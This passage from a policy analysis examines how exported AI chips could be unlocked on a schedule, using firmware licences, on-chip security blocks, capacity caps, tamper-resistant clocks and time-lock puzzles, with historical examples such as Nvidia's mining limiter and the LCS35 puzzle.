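The limiter also had to recognise what the card was doing, which gave miners another way around it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that some miners mined ethereum and a second currency at once to use the card's full capacity. The limit never applied to many other currencies. A schedule that restricts certain uses of an AI chip, such as training large models, would have a similar weakness. Restricting total capacity should be harder to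 evade because it doesn't require identifying the work.

#### The driver that removed it

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. On 13 October, TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia's latest driver, version 522.25, no longer contained the limiter. Nvidia did not mention the change in the release notes. One owner of an RTX 3080 Ti had noticed the change when the card's mining speed doubled to 112 million calculations per second.

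PC Gamer tested the same model with different mining software and a related currency, ethereum classic. The speed rose by about 37 per cent, from 75 million calculations per second with an older driver to just over 103 million with the new one. The two results differ considerably, but both show that a software update was enough to lift the restriction.

TechPowerUp suggested that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, because mining was no longer profitable. It estimated that a card would have needed about 600 million calculations per second to come close to breaking even, nearly six times the rate it had measured. Nvidia seems more likely to have removed the limiter because the company no longer needed it.

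Owners had to install the new driver to benefit, and they had no reason to refuse. Nvidia would have found it much harder to add the limiter to cards people already owned, since miners could have stayed on the old driver. This difference would help protect country B after its chips had unlocked, but it would not help B get the unlock if that still required a new driver or a new signature.

### Who could unlock and who could refuse

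| System | Who could unlock | Who could refuse | When the vendor lost interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, permanent activation | The customer, with a code from IBM | IBM, until it issued the code | No such case in IBM's documents |
| IBM, Capacity Backup | The customer, with a record already on the machine | IBM, when the customer ordered or renewed the record | No such case in IBM's documents |
| Intel On Demand | The customer, with a key for one processor | Intel or the server maker, until one of them issued the key | Existing activations should last; access to new keys is uncertain |
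| Nvidia's mining limiter | Nvidia, by releasing a driver (and some miners, by evading the limit) | Nvidia | Nvidia removed the limiter |

Nvidia and Intel both lost interest in a restriction, with opposite results for owners. Nvidia was still writing drivers for these cards, so it could remove the limiter from the next one with little effort. If it had stopped releasing drivers, the limiter would have stayed in place after Nvidia had no more use for it. Intel's chips were locked by default and each unlock required a running service, so owners could no longer unlock them once Intel shut the service down. Country B should therefore not assume that a restriction will disappear once Country A has no more reason for it, because someone must still remove it unless the chip can do so by itself.

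A manufacturer could avoid this by issuing the permission before the customer needs it, as IBM did with Capacity Backup. Before shipping the chips, it could install a signed licence containing all the unlock dates. The schedule would then continue even if the manufacturer abandoned the product or went out of business, as long as the chip could tell the time and kept the same firmware.

These systems are much weaker evidence about whether a vendor would keep a promise it regretted. IBM and Intel earned money from each unlock, so they wanted to issue codes. Nvidia had nothing left to protect by October 2022. Country A would have to allow the unlock when it might earn nothing from it and lose part of its lead, and none of the three companies was ever in that position.

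## A firmware licence rewritten as a schedule

A licence on exported AI chips would have to work even if their owners tried to break it, whereas IBM and Intel sold activation codes to customers who had little reason to attack the lock. CNAS suggested starting with a firmware update, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes what the update would contain. Petrie wanted the simplest form of offline licensing that a chip maker could release within a year, including for chips it had already sold.

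Petrie designed the licences to cut off smuggled or stolen chips, but a government could instead use them to permit more computation each year until no limit remains. Most of the design would carry over, though it gives the chip no way to check the date.

### How the 2024 design works

Each licence is a small file containing the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or a million billion. The regulator signs the file, and the chip checks the signature with a public key in its firmware. The manufacturer signs that firmware, so an owner cannot swap in a different key, although the manufacturer could.

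Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, and it is easy to write rules about time in use. The firmware could also detect tampering by comparing a chip's clocks, since many chips probably have several.

After secure boot, the chip goes through four steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the device number matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used, the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and the signature is valid.
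2. If it finds no such licence, it reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Ideally the chip would store several licences, so that work does not stop whenever one runs out.

The record in step 3 needs memory that the owner cannot rewrite, because otherwise the owner could erase it and reuse one licence for ever. Petrie suggests spare fuses, like those used for the version counter. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which limits how many licences it can use in its lifetime, so the regulator may have to allow more cycles in each licence. A variant in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, writes one bit per licence and needs about 2,000 bits for daily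 licences over five years.

A chip without suitable memory could instead request each licence with a fresh nonce. But the regulator cannot sign a reply until the chip has produced the nonce, so it cannot issue licences years ahead.

Petrie does not say which body should approve licences, but thinks it probably should not be the chip maker, which might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The chip maker could still distribute the licences from its servers. Country B would benefit from this conflict of interest, because a chip maker wants satisfied customers, whereas country A's regulator may have a reason to stall.

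Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that a sturdier version would take six. The work is probably simpler than for Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware does not have to recognise what the chip is doing. But in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D". The H100 already has counters that a licence could use, but Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

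*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for halting large AI training runs worldwide, rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. Petrie also accepts that such licensing would be open to physical attacks. But those attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

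### Three years of licences

Petrie does not discuss raising the allowance over time, so the steps in the schedule below are invented for illustration. Suppose A delivers chips to B on 1 January 2027 and promises that from 1 January 2030 they will run at full capacity without licences.

At 1.7 gigahertz, a plausible speed for such a chip, a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A chip that runs all year therefore needs about 54 licences. A could allow roughly a quarter of that number in the first year, half in the second and the full number in the third.

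| Year | Licences per chip | Days of continuous running | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13 | 88.5 | 24% |
| 2028 | 27 | 183.8 | 50% |
| 2029 | 54 | 367.6 | 100% |
| From 2030 | None needed | No limit | 100% |

Petrie's design needs an addition to support the permanent unlock. A licence for 10¹⁸ cycles would last more than 18 years, but the chip loses any unused allowance when it loses power. A special licence could instead make the firmware burn a fuse. The firmware would check the fuse at every start and skip the meter if the fuse was burned.

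The lost allowance also matters before 2030. A restart at a random moment wastes half a licence on average, or 3.4 days of work, which is about 4 per cent of a chip's allowance for 2027. Smaller licences would waste less but use more fuses. If each licence takes one bit, the 94 licences and the final unlock need 95 bits, which may or may not fit in the spare space. Daily licences would need about 640 bits. Yearly licences would need only four, but B could lose most of a year's allowance in a single restart.

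### When to hand over the licences

These licences aren't tied to particular years, so their number limits how much work B can do in total but not when B does it. If A hands over all 94 at the start, B can load each one as soon as the previous one runs out and use them all in 94 × 6.8 ≈ 640 days of continuous running. B's chips would run for all of 2027 instead of 88 days of it, and would use up the last licence in early October 2028. They would then stand idle for 15 months, until A issued the permanent unlock.

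If A includes the permanent unlock in the first delivery, the schedule has no effect. Petrie's chip accepts any licence number higher than the last one it used, so B could load the unlock on the first day. If A changed the rule so that the chip accepted only the next number in the sequence, B would run at full capacity through the 94 licences and reach the unlock after 640 days.

A could instead deliver each year's licences on 1 January. B could still use the first 13 by the end of March 2027, but would then have to wait for the next batch. This protects A, but B has to trust A again every January, because the chips are fail-closed and A can break its promise by not delivering more licences. If A stops after the first year, B has received 13 of the 94 licences (14 per cent). If A stops after the second, B has received 40 (43 per cent) and has let inspectors into its data centres for two-thirds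 of the agreed period.

Monthly deliveries would prevent B from getting far ahead, but would give A twelve chances a year to stall. Alternatively, A could deposit all the licences with a third party that releases them on the agreed dates. B would then have to trust that party to be independent and to resist pressure from A.

### Why a schedule depends on stockpiling

Petrie lists stockpiling as a threat, because an owner who saves licences can keep using the chips after the regulator stops issuing new ones. To make this harder, the regulator could require attestation that a chip has used its existing licences before issuing more. A chip that holds only one licence at a time stops within 6.8 days of the regulator's decision, whereas a chip with 54 in store can run for another year.

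B needs that year so that it can keep operating during a backlog at A's regulator or a change of government. A cannot withhold licences it has already handed over. Delivering them early would be easy. At 95 files each, 50,000 chips would need 4.75 million files, which even at a kilobyte per file would total less than 5 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

But the same stockpile lets B run ahead of the schedule. Twenty spare licences would protect B against 136 days without a delivery, and would also let it do 136 days of work early. Changing the batch size cannot limit the early work without also reducing the protection. A start date on each licence could, but the chip would then need a source of the date that both countries trust. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences that combine a budget with a time window.

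A could still use attestation to see how quickly B was using its licences. But if A could refuse further licences because of what it found, B would again depend on A's judgement.

### Choosing what to cap

A does not have to limit clock cycles. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its threshold as a total amount of computing or as a processing speed. A could also limit how many chips B connects together, or what B uses them for. Invented schedules for the four options might look like this:

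| What A caps | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per chip | 13 licences | 27 licences | 54 licences |
| Speed of each chip | One quarter | One half | Full |
| Chips in one cluster | 1,000 | 10,000 | No limit |
| Permitted work | Running existing models | Adapting existing models | Any work |

#### Cycles and speed

The cycle and speed schedules permit almost the same total work over the three years, but they differ in how quickly B can do it. Suppose B has 50,000 H100s, about the basic cap for a middle-tier country under the 2025 export timetable, and they achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. With 13 licences per chip, B could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations by the end of March 2027, enough for a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues note that a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.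 If the chips were held to a quarter of their speed, the same run would take nearly the whole year.

A speed cap also stops B from saving up capacity, because a chip left idle in January cannot catch up in February. Under a cap on cycles, B could run a quarter of its chips at full speed all year to serve the public, or run every chip at once for a single large project. A might be happy with the first use but alarmed by the second.

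Chip makers can slow a chip in several ways. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of an older Nvidia chip in which restricting parts of the memory system reduced performance in steps. Lowering the clock frequency also worked in the simulations, but it was a coarser control.

A speed cap alone does not enforce dates, because if A hands over the signed permission for full speed in 2027, B can load it that year. Adding a cycle count would prevent this. A chip held to 425 megahertz, a quarter of its full speed of 1.7 gigahertz, needs at least a year to run 1.34 × 10¹⁶ cycles. The firmware could then raise the limit to half speed, and to full speed after another 2.68 × 10¹⁶ cycles, which would take at least a second year. A could install both steps before delivery and would not have to sign anything later.

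The chip would have to store its progress when the power was off. Burning one fuse per month of running would take only 24 fuses over the two years, though a restart could lose up to a month's progress. As with IBM's powered-on days, time spent switched off would not count towards the unlock. The scheme also relies on B being unable to speed up the clock or alter the count. Still, the unlock would not depend on how hard B works or on whether A delivers a licence.

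#### Cluster size

Limiting cluster size would let B use every chip at full speed from the start, but only for smaller jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe two methods. One fixes in advance which chips can exchange data at high speed. The other sets a maximum number of connected chips, which a trusted authority can change. The adjustable limit suits a schedule better because it can be raised. It also avoids the difficulty of replacing failed chips in a fixed group.

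The main weakness is that developers are learning to train models across separate clusters that exchange little data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. He also rates limits built into the chips as "speculative". O'Gara and colleagues expect these advances to have less effect on licences, because a licensed chip uses up its allowance wherever it is.

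This objection is stronger against a permanent limit than a temporary one. A has promised to remove the limit by 2030, so it needs the limit to work mainly in 2027 and 2028. But the research that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite dates from 2025, so the limit may already be weak when the chips arrive.

#### Permitted work

For a country that mainly wants to run existing models, a limit on training would be the least burdensome of the four. But the chip, or a monitor nearby, would have to detect training. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on jobs that owners have disguised. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could add irrelevant calculations so that the classifiers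 misidentify the job.

Accuracy of 95 per cent may be enough to flag jobs for an inspector, but it is poor for a chip that stops jobs automatically, because some errors would interrupt legitimate work. Developers can also get more out of a model by using more computing power when they run it, as Ansari notes, so a ban on training does not cover everything A might worry about.

A speed cap avoids both these problems and those of cluster limits. It is probably the best of the four as a basis for a schedule, although it also slows harmless work.

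### What the capacity is worth by 2030

B's chips will be three years old when the last limit disappears. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its short *Data Insights* analyses that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If this trend continues, the total will double four times between January 2027 and January 2030. A chip delivered in January 2027 will then have about a sixteenth as much computing power relative to quarterly sales as it did when it was new.

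This loss is faster than the increases in the example schedule. A doubling every nine months means growth of about 2.5 times a year, so the permitted part of each chip shrinks relative to current sales even as A raises the limit:

| January | Permitted share of capacity | Weight of a full chip against current sales | Weight of the permitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 2028 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
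| 2029 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| 2030 | 100% | 6% | 6% |

To keep B's position level until 2029, the limit would have to increase by a factor of 2.5 each year, for example from 16 per cent to 40 per cent and then to 100 per cent. With the same end date, the limit would have to start lower.

The decline also affects what B should pay. Over the three years, the schedule gives B about 58 per cent of the work an unrestricted chip could do, but most of that work comes late. If a day of computing in 2028 is worth 40 per cent of a day in 2027, and a day in 2029 is worth 16 per cent, B gets computing worth 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.61 of an unrestricted chip's first-year output. An unrestricted chip would provide 1 + 0.40 + 0.16 = 1.56, so B receives only 39 per cent of the value.

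These figures assume that sales keep growing at the recent rate, which they may not. Epoch AI reports that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. If sales doubled only every 18 months, a chip would keep a quarter of its weight after three years instead of a sixteenth.

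Older chips also fall behind more slowly when compared with all the chips in use. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of Nvidia's products found that older generations tend to fall below half of the company's total installed computing power about four years after they are introduced. But for some work, they may fall behind faster than raw computing power suggests. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times.

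This decline should reassure A if A mainly wants to stay ahead, because an old chip at full capacity is a smaller threat in 2030 than it would have been in 2027. But if A fears that B will reach a particular dangerous capability, waiting may make the same chip more of a threat. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that after a capability is first demonstrated, matching it usually gets cheaper over time, thanks to better chips, better algorithms and shared know-how. B's chips will not get faster, but better algorithms could let them do things in 2030 that they could not do in 2027.

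For the same reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise computing thresholds quickly, since better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated. A revision might lower a limit, which a scheduled unlock is supposed to rule out. Before the sale, A therefore has to consider what B could do with the chips in 2030, allowing for several years of progress in software.

Because the chips' value keeps falling, even a short delay hurts B. If A holds back the final unlock for nine months, B's chips will count for half as much relative to current sales, even though A has refused nothing. B could ask instead for a fixed share of each year's new chips. But a licence can only raise the capacity of chips B already has, so B would again depend on A's export licences for new ones.

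## Licence checks built into the silicon

Petrie's firmware licence relies on one program to perform the check, so anyone who can replace that program can remove the check. In September 2025 Petrie published a design that moves the check into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. This design would work only on new chips, because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. Whether it could support a schedule depends mostly on the number that each circuit sends when requesting a licence.

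### Ten thousand small gates

Petrie calls these circuits security blocks. Each one controls a small job that the chip cannot do without, such as part of an addition or a switch that sends data left or right. The block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and it does not do its job.
2. The block produces a nonce. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever signs licences.
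3. The signer returns a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a stated amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

In Petrie's design, the chip's results are wrong if a few blocks stop. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to get past a computer system's defences, but an owner who wanted to use this chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

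The blocks take up little space. Most of each block is circuitry for checking signatures, which Petrie estimates at about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

The figure of 9,000 gates is probably too low for this purpose. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor of 8,958 gates that works with 163-bit numbers. Designers now usually choose 256 bits, which takes a larger circuit. Even at three times the size, 10,000 blocks would fill only 1.5 per cent of the chip. Speed shouldn't be a problem either. The main step in checking a signature takes the processor 285,000 clock cycles, and each check uses that step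 about twice. At 100 megahertz, far below the speed of an AI chip, a check would take about 6 milliseconds.

Reliability could be harder to ensure. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects the usual methods of chip design to control the risk. Those methods would have to work very well. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 per cent of chips would lose a block, or about 500 in a fleet of 50,000.

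Ansari sees another weakness in the blocks, which lie exposed across the whole chip with no single protective boundary. For international agreements, Ansari favours a separate processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect but also a single point of failure, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

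A security block is either working or stopped, so it limits how much a chip computes but not how fast. A schedule of rising speeds would need extra circuits, such as the memory throttles that Ma and Forzani simulated. These are small, adding fewer than about 10,000 one-bit memory cells, and cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The effect depended on the task, however. Shrinking a shared cache (fast memory on the chip) slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt, but hardly affected the stage in which it writes the answer. Adding a delay to the same cache slowed the writing stage and hardly affected the reading stage. If country A promised country B "half speed" in 2028, the two would have to agree which tasks that speed applied to.

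### Keys that no update can replace

The manufacturer stores the public key used to check licences in the block's mask ROM, memory whose contents are set by the physical pattern of the circuit. Petrie prefers this to burning the key into fuses after manufacture, when someone could burn in the wrong key by accident or on purpose.

With the firmware licence, the manufacturer could sign an update that replaced the public key or skipped the check, but it could not change the key or bypass the check in a security block. The firmware only carries messages to and from the blocks, and Petrie's design treats everything outside a block as untrusted. Country A can therefore be more confident that the manufacturer will not unlock B's chips early, whether by mistake or under pressure.

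B gains much less, because B is worried about updates that add a limit, and the hard-wired key prevents updates from removing the existing one. If firmware stopped delivering licences, every allowance would stay at zero. Firmware can also slow a chip in ways that don't involve the blocks.

Both countries also have to trust the factory. Country A needs to know that no block has a hidden bypass, and Country B needs to know that the chip has no second off-switch. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique gives enough protection, so inspectors would need several.

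### Random requests need a live signer

In Petrie's main version, each nonce is a random 128-bit number. Suppose block 7 on one of B's chips produces 48,213 (a real nonce can have up to 39 digits). A signs a licence for 48,213, and the block starts work. Then the data centre loses power, and the allowance goes back to zero. When the power returns, block 7 produces 90,377. The old licence no longer works, so B has to send the new number to A and wait for an answer.

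A could not have signed that answer in advance without covering every possible nonce, which would take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ licences.

B can't count on a number coming up again, either. Petrie considers a million chips that use two licences per block per day for five years. With 10,000 blocks per chip, that comes to about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. (The paper's footnote has 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total fits 10,000.)

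Larger licences would not solve the problem. On delivery, A could sign a licence large enough for three years of work, but the first restart would erase it. These blocks have no lasting memory to record that a limit has ended, so B would still be asking for licences long after 2030.

If a chip had 10,000 separately licensed blocks, each sending a 128-bit (16-byte) nonce, it would send out 160 kilobytes for each round of licences. If 50,000 such chips restarted together, the licence issuer would have to produce 500 million signatures. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. Petrie also expects some owners to worry that the nonces could leak data, especially from data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks. The worry is reasonable, because a random number looks just like an encrypted message.

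To cover breaks in communication, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. This would protect B if a cable were cut, but not if A decided to stop signing licences.

A's one way to give up control of these chips permanently is to publish its signing key on 1 January 2030, which would let B sign its own licences. But A would still have to act on the day, and it would also lose control of every smuggled chip that relied on the same key. Petrie recommends separate keys for separate batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. This would also let A give up control of B's batch alone. Because the key is in the wiring, the manufacturer would have to alter at least one of the masks (the stencils for printing a chip's layers) for each batch.

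### Counted requests can have answers years ahead

Petrie also sketches a version without random numbers, because it is hard to verify that a generator is truly random. Each block joins its own identifier and a counter to make the nonce. Whenever the block uses a licence, it burns one of its roughly 2,000 write-once bits and the count rises by one.

Block 7 now makes requests 7-0, 7-1, 7-2 and so on, and A knows all of them before the chip exists. A can therefore sign the matching licences in 2026 and deliver them with the hardware. If the power fails while the block is using its licence for 7-1, its next request is 7-2, and B already has that licence on file. B can't jump to the end of the series, as it could with the firmware licence, because the block accepts only the licence for its current count.

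The licence files would be large but manageable. Monthly licences for three years come to 36 per block, or 360,000 per chip. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, they would take up 23 megabytes per chip and about 1.2 terabytes for 50,000 chips, which fits on a single hard disk. Daily licences would take up about 35 terabytes. B would also need spare licences, because a restart still erases whatever remains of the current one.

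The counter eventually runs out. If B used a licence every day from 2027 to 2029, it would burn 1,096 of the 2,000 bits. The remaining 904 would last until June 2032, when the chip would stop permanently. A scheduled unlock would therefore need one more bit. The final licence would burn this bit, and each block would check it at every start.

Codes of this kind already work on much cheaper equipment. OpenPAYGO is an open system for devices such as home solar kits, which customers pay for in instalments. The customer types a nine-digit code into the device to buy more days of use. EnAccess' *Setting up OpenPAYGO Tokens* explains that each code carries a count, and that the device rejects any count it has already passed. The device also accepts a code up to 30 places ahead, in case the customer has lost earlier codes.

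One of the codes in EnAccess's test permanently switches off the payment limit, and the next switches it back on with no days left. A customer could choose not to enter the second code, but B would be better off with a device that doesn't recognise such a code at all. Petrie's licences, by contrast, can only add to an allowance.

OpenPAYGO's counter puts the codes in order but does not measure the days between them, so the device also needs a clock. EnAccess' *Requirements for OpenPAYGO Tokens* specifies one that drifts by less than about six hours a year and keeps running on a backup battery. Petrie's blocks have no clock, so B could run ahead of the schedule, as it could with the firmware licence.

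Choosing the counter also gives up some security. Petrie wants each chip to contain several kinds of block, so that an unexpected weakness in one kind does not unlock everything. Two of the alternatives, one with shared secret keys and one with no cryptography, use random nonces. Since the chip needs all its blocks, even a small share of blocks with random nonces would force B to ask A for fresh licences. A chip built for a schedule would therefore need counters in all its blocks, and its record of used licences would depend partly on equipment outside them.

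### If the signing keys disappear

A public key built into a chip's wiring cannot be replaced. Petrie therefore warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. The proposed safeguards are encrypted backups in several places, purpose-built devices for storing the keys, and strict control over who can get near them.

A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together. *Resourced Authority* describes a hardware ceiling that no licence can exceed. This would also limit the damage, but a schedule would need the ceiling set at its final level from the first day. Adding signers can, however, make the loss of a key more likely. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key for its 2025 election among three trustees and needed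 all three to count the votes. One trustee lost their part, and the association had to hold the vote again, this time requiring only two of the three (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

If each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing a key over the life of the chips, and the losses are independent, the odds are:

| Who must sign | Chance that signing becomes impossible | Holders who could misuse the key together |
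|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 1 |
| All of three | 14.3% | 3 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2 |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 3 |

The cryptographers could rerun their election, but B could not rewire its chips. B would be in the same position if A falsely claimed to have lost the keys.

With the counter version, B would already hold its licences, so losing the keys would not interrupt the schedule. A could even delete the signing key on purpose. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar commitment, in which the owner of some bitcoin signs a future payment and then deletes the key, so that the bitcoin can move only through that payment. According to the paper, one party generally cannot prove to another that it has deleted a key, so anyone who doubts the deletion must hold one of the required keys, sign as well, and then delete their own.

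B would gain little from such a deletion, because a new licence could not take anything away from B. A would no longer have to worry about theft, but nobody could then sign licences for replacement chips or correct a faulty set.

### The same 90 days

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend, and treats a government that attacks the chips openly as a harder case. Random nonces work very well against a secret project because a thief has to unplug a chip to move it, and the chip then stays useless until the signer approves it again. With the counter version, a thief who also copied the licence files could use the chip until those licences ran out.

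As with stockpiled firmware licences, if B itself can run for 90 days without A's help, A needs 90 days to stop B.

A government that wants an emergency brake should choose random nonces, and should not call the result a scheduled unlock. B has good reason to insist on the counter, because it admits inspectors before it receives the unlocks.

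## How a chip can know that the date has come

Country B can hold all of Petrie's counted licences before the chips arrive. Country A then cannot stall, but B can load the licences early. To prevent early loading, either the chip needs a reliable source of the date or the licence has to stay unreadable until the date arrives.

### A clock with its own battery

Most computers keep the date while they are switched off. A quartz crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second, a circuit counts the vibrations, and a small battery powers both. A typical error of 20 parts per million makes the clock gain or lose about half an hour in three years, which hardly matters for a licence that takes effect on a set date.

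An owner who wants the clock to be wrong is a bigger problem. The crystal is normally a separate part on the circuit board, so B could disconnect it and feed the counter a signal 36 times as fast, making it count three years in a month. A designer could put the crystal, counter and battery inside a protective enclosure. The chip could also compare the clock with a second oscillator built into the silicon, which is less accurate but much harder to reach. If the second oscillator is accurate to 5 per cent, B can gain only about 55 days in three years before the comparison detects the tampering. The enclosure still matters because the comparison works only while the chip has power.

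*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that depends on this kind of clock. The design, flexHEG, adds a small processor that checks whether the owner is using an AI chip within agreed rules, and an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip in response. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the processor's requirements. They also suggest a battery to keep the tamper sensors working if someone cuts the power, and the same battery could run the clock.

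flexHEG would use the clock to make operating licences expire. Each licence also sets the oldest firmware version that the chip may run, so an owner who needs a new licence every three months can ignore a firmware update for three months at most. Shorter licences would bring in updates faster but make more work for operators. Petrie and Aarne would accept a cycle counter in place of the clock, but they warn that an owner could secretly leave chips idle to save up the permitted time.

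Someone also has to set the clock correctly at the start. If the factory sets it two years behind, B's chips will unlock in 2032. B could catch this by asking for the clock's reading in a signed attestation report before paying. A clock that loses power later is harder to deal with, because whoever has the authority to reset it can choose the date.

A faulty clock has opposite effects on the two kinds of chip:

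| What happens to the clock | Fail-open chip with an unlock date | Fail-closed chip with an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | The unlock never comes | The licence never expires |
| It goes back to an earlier date | The wait starts again | An expired licence may work again |
| It jumps ahead | The chip unlocks early | The chip stops early |

The owner of a fail-closed chip could keep one licence going indefinitely by removing the battery, so the chip has to stop whenever it loses the time. The owner of a fail-open chip benefits from keeping the battery working, so the main danger is an ordinary fault. If 1 per cent of the batteries in a fleet of 50,000 chips fail before 2030, 500 chips will stay restricted until someone resets their clocks. If A alone can sign the correct time, A can delay those resets. Burning a fuse at each step of the schedule would at least prevent a chip that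 lost the time in 2029 from going back to its 2027 limit.

### Puzzles that take years to solve

The chip doesn't need a clock if nobody can read the licence before the unlock date. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) proposed encrypting a message so that the reader can get the key only by completing a very long calculation. Making the reader guess a short key wouldn't reliably delay them, because a thousand computers can guess a thousand times as fast as one, and a lucky guess could come on the first day.

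They used repeated squaring instead. Each squaring starts from the result of the previous one, so extra computers barely help. As a small example, take the number 253, which is 11 × 23. Start with 2, square it, divide by 253 and keep only the remainder, then repeat. Ten squarings give:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

(The 3 appears because 16² is 256, which leaves 3 after division by 253.) Suppose A wants to hide the number 100. A publishes 100 + 71 = 171, together with the starting number, the divisor 253 and the instruction to square ten times. B does the ten squarings, reaches 71 and subtracts it from 171 to get 100.

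A has a shortcut because A knows that 253 is 11 × 23. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power of 1,024. A calculates (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 and replaces the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. When divided by 253, 2¹⁴⁴ also leaves a remainder of 71. This saves little work when there are only ten squarings, but for a million squarings the exponent shrinks to 56, and A can get the answer, 163, with seven multiplications. Anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do all million steps. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

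A puzzle of this kind measures work, which is only loosely related to time. Rivest and colleagues point out that a computer has to work on the puzzle continuously, so a ten-year puzzle started five years late will be solved about fifteen years after it was set. They thought the method was best for delays of under a month, and preferred trusted agents where the timing had to be precise.

### The 35-year puzzle that took 20

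Rivest set a much longer puzzle, LCS35, in April 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He wanted it to take 35 years to solve, and the answer would open a time capsule.

That required a forecast of computer speeds up to 2034. Rivest explains the calculation in a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, and assumed that speeds would rise by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and 7.5 per cent a year after that. This led to a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings.

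Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019 with an ordinary desktop processor. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives the computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. On 10 May a team called Cryptophage also solved it, after only two months. It used a new squaring method on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange.

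Rivest said in the talk that the forecast was "within a factor of two", which is true of the dates, but the error in speed was much larger. On Rivest's assumptions, a computer in 2019 would do about 65,000 squarings a second. Fabrot averaged about 780,000, or 12 times the forecast, and Cryptophage about 15 million, or 230 times. The date forecast looks more accurate than the speed forecast mainly because nobody who solved the puzzle had started in 1999.

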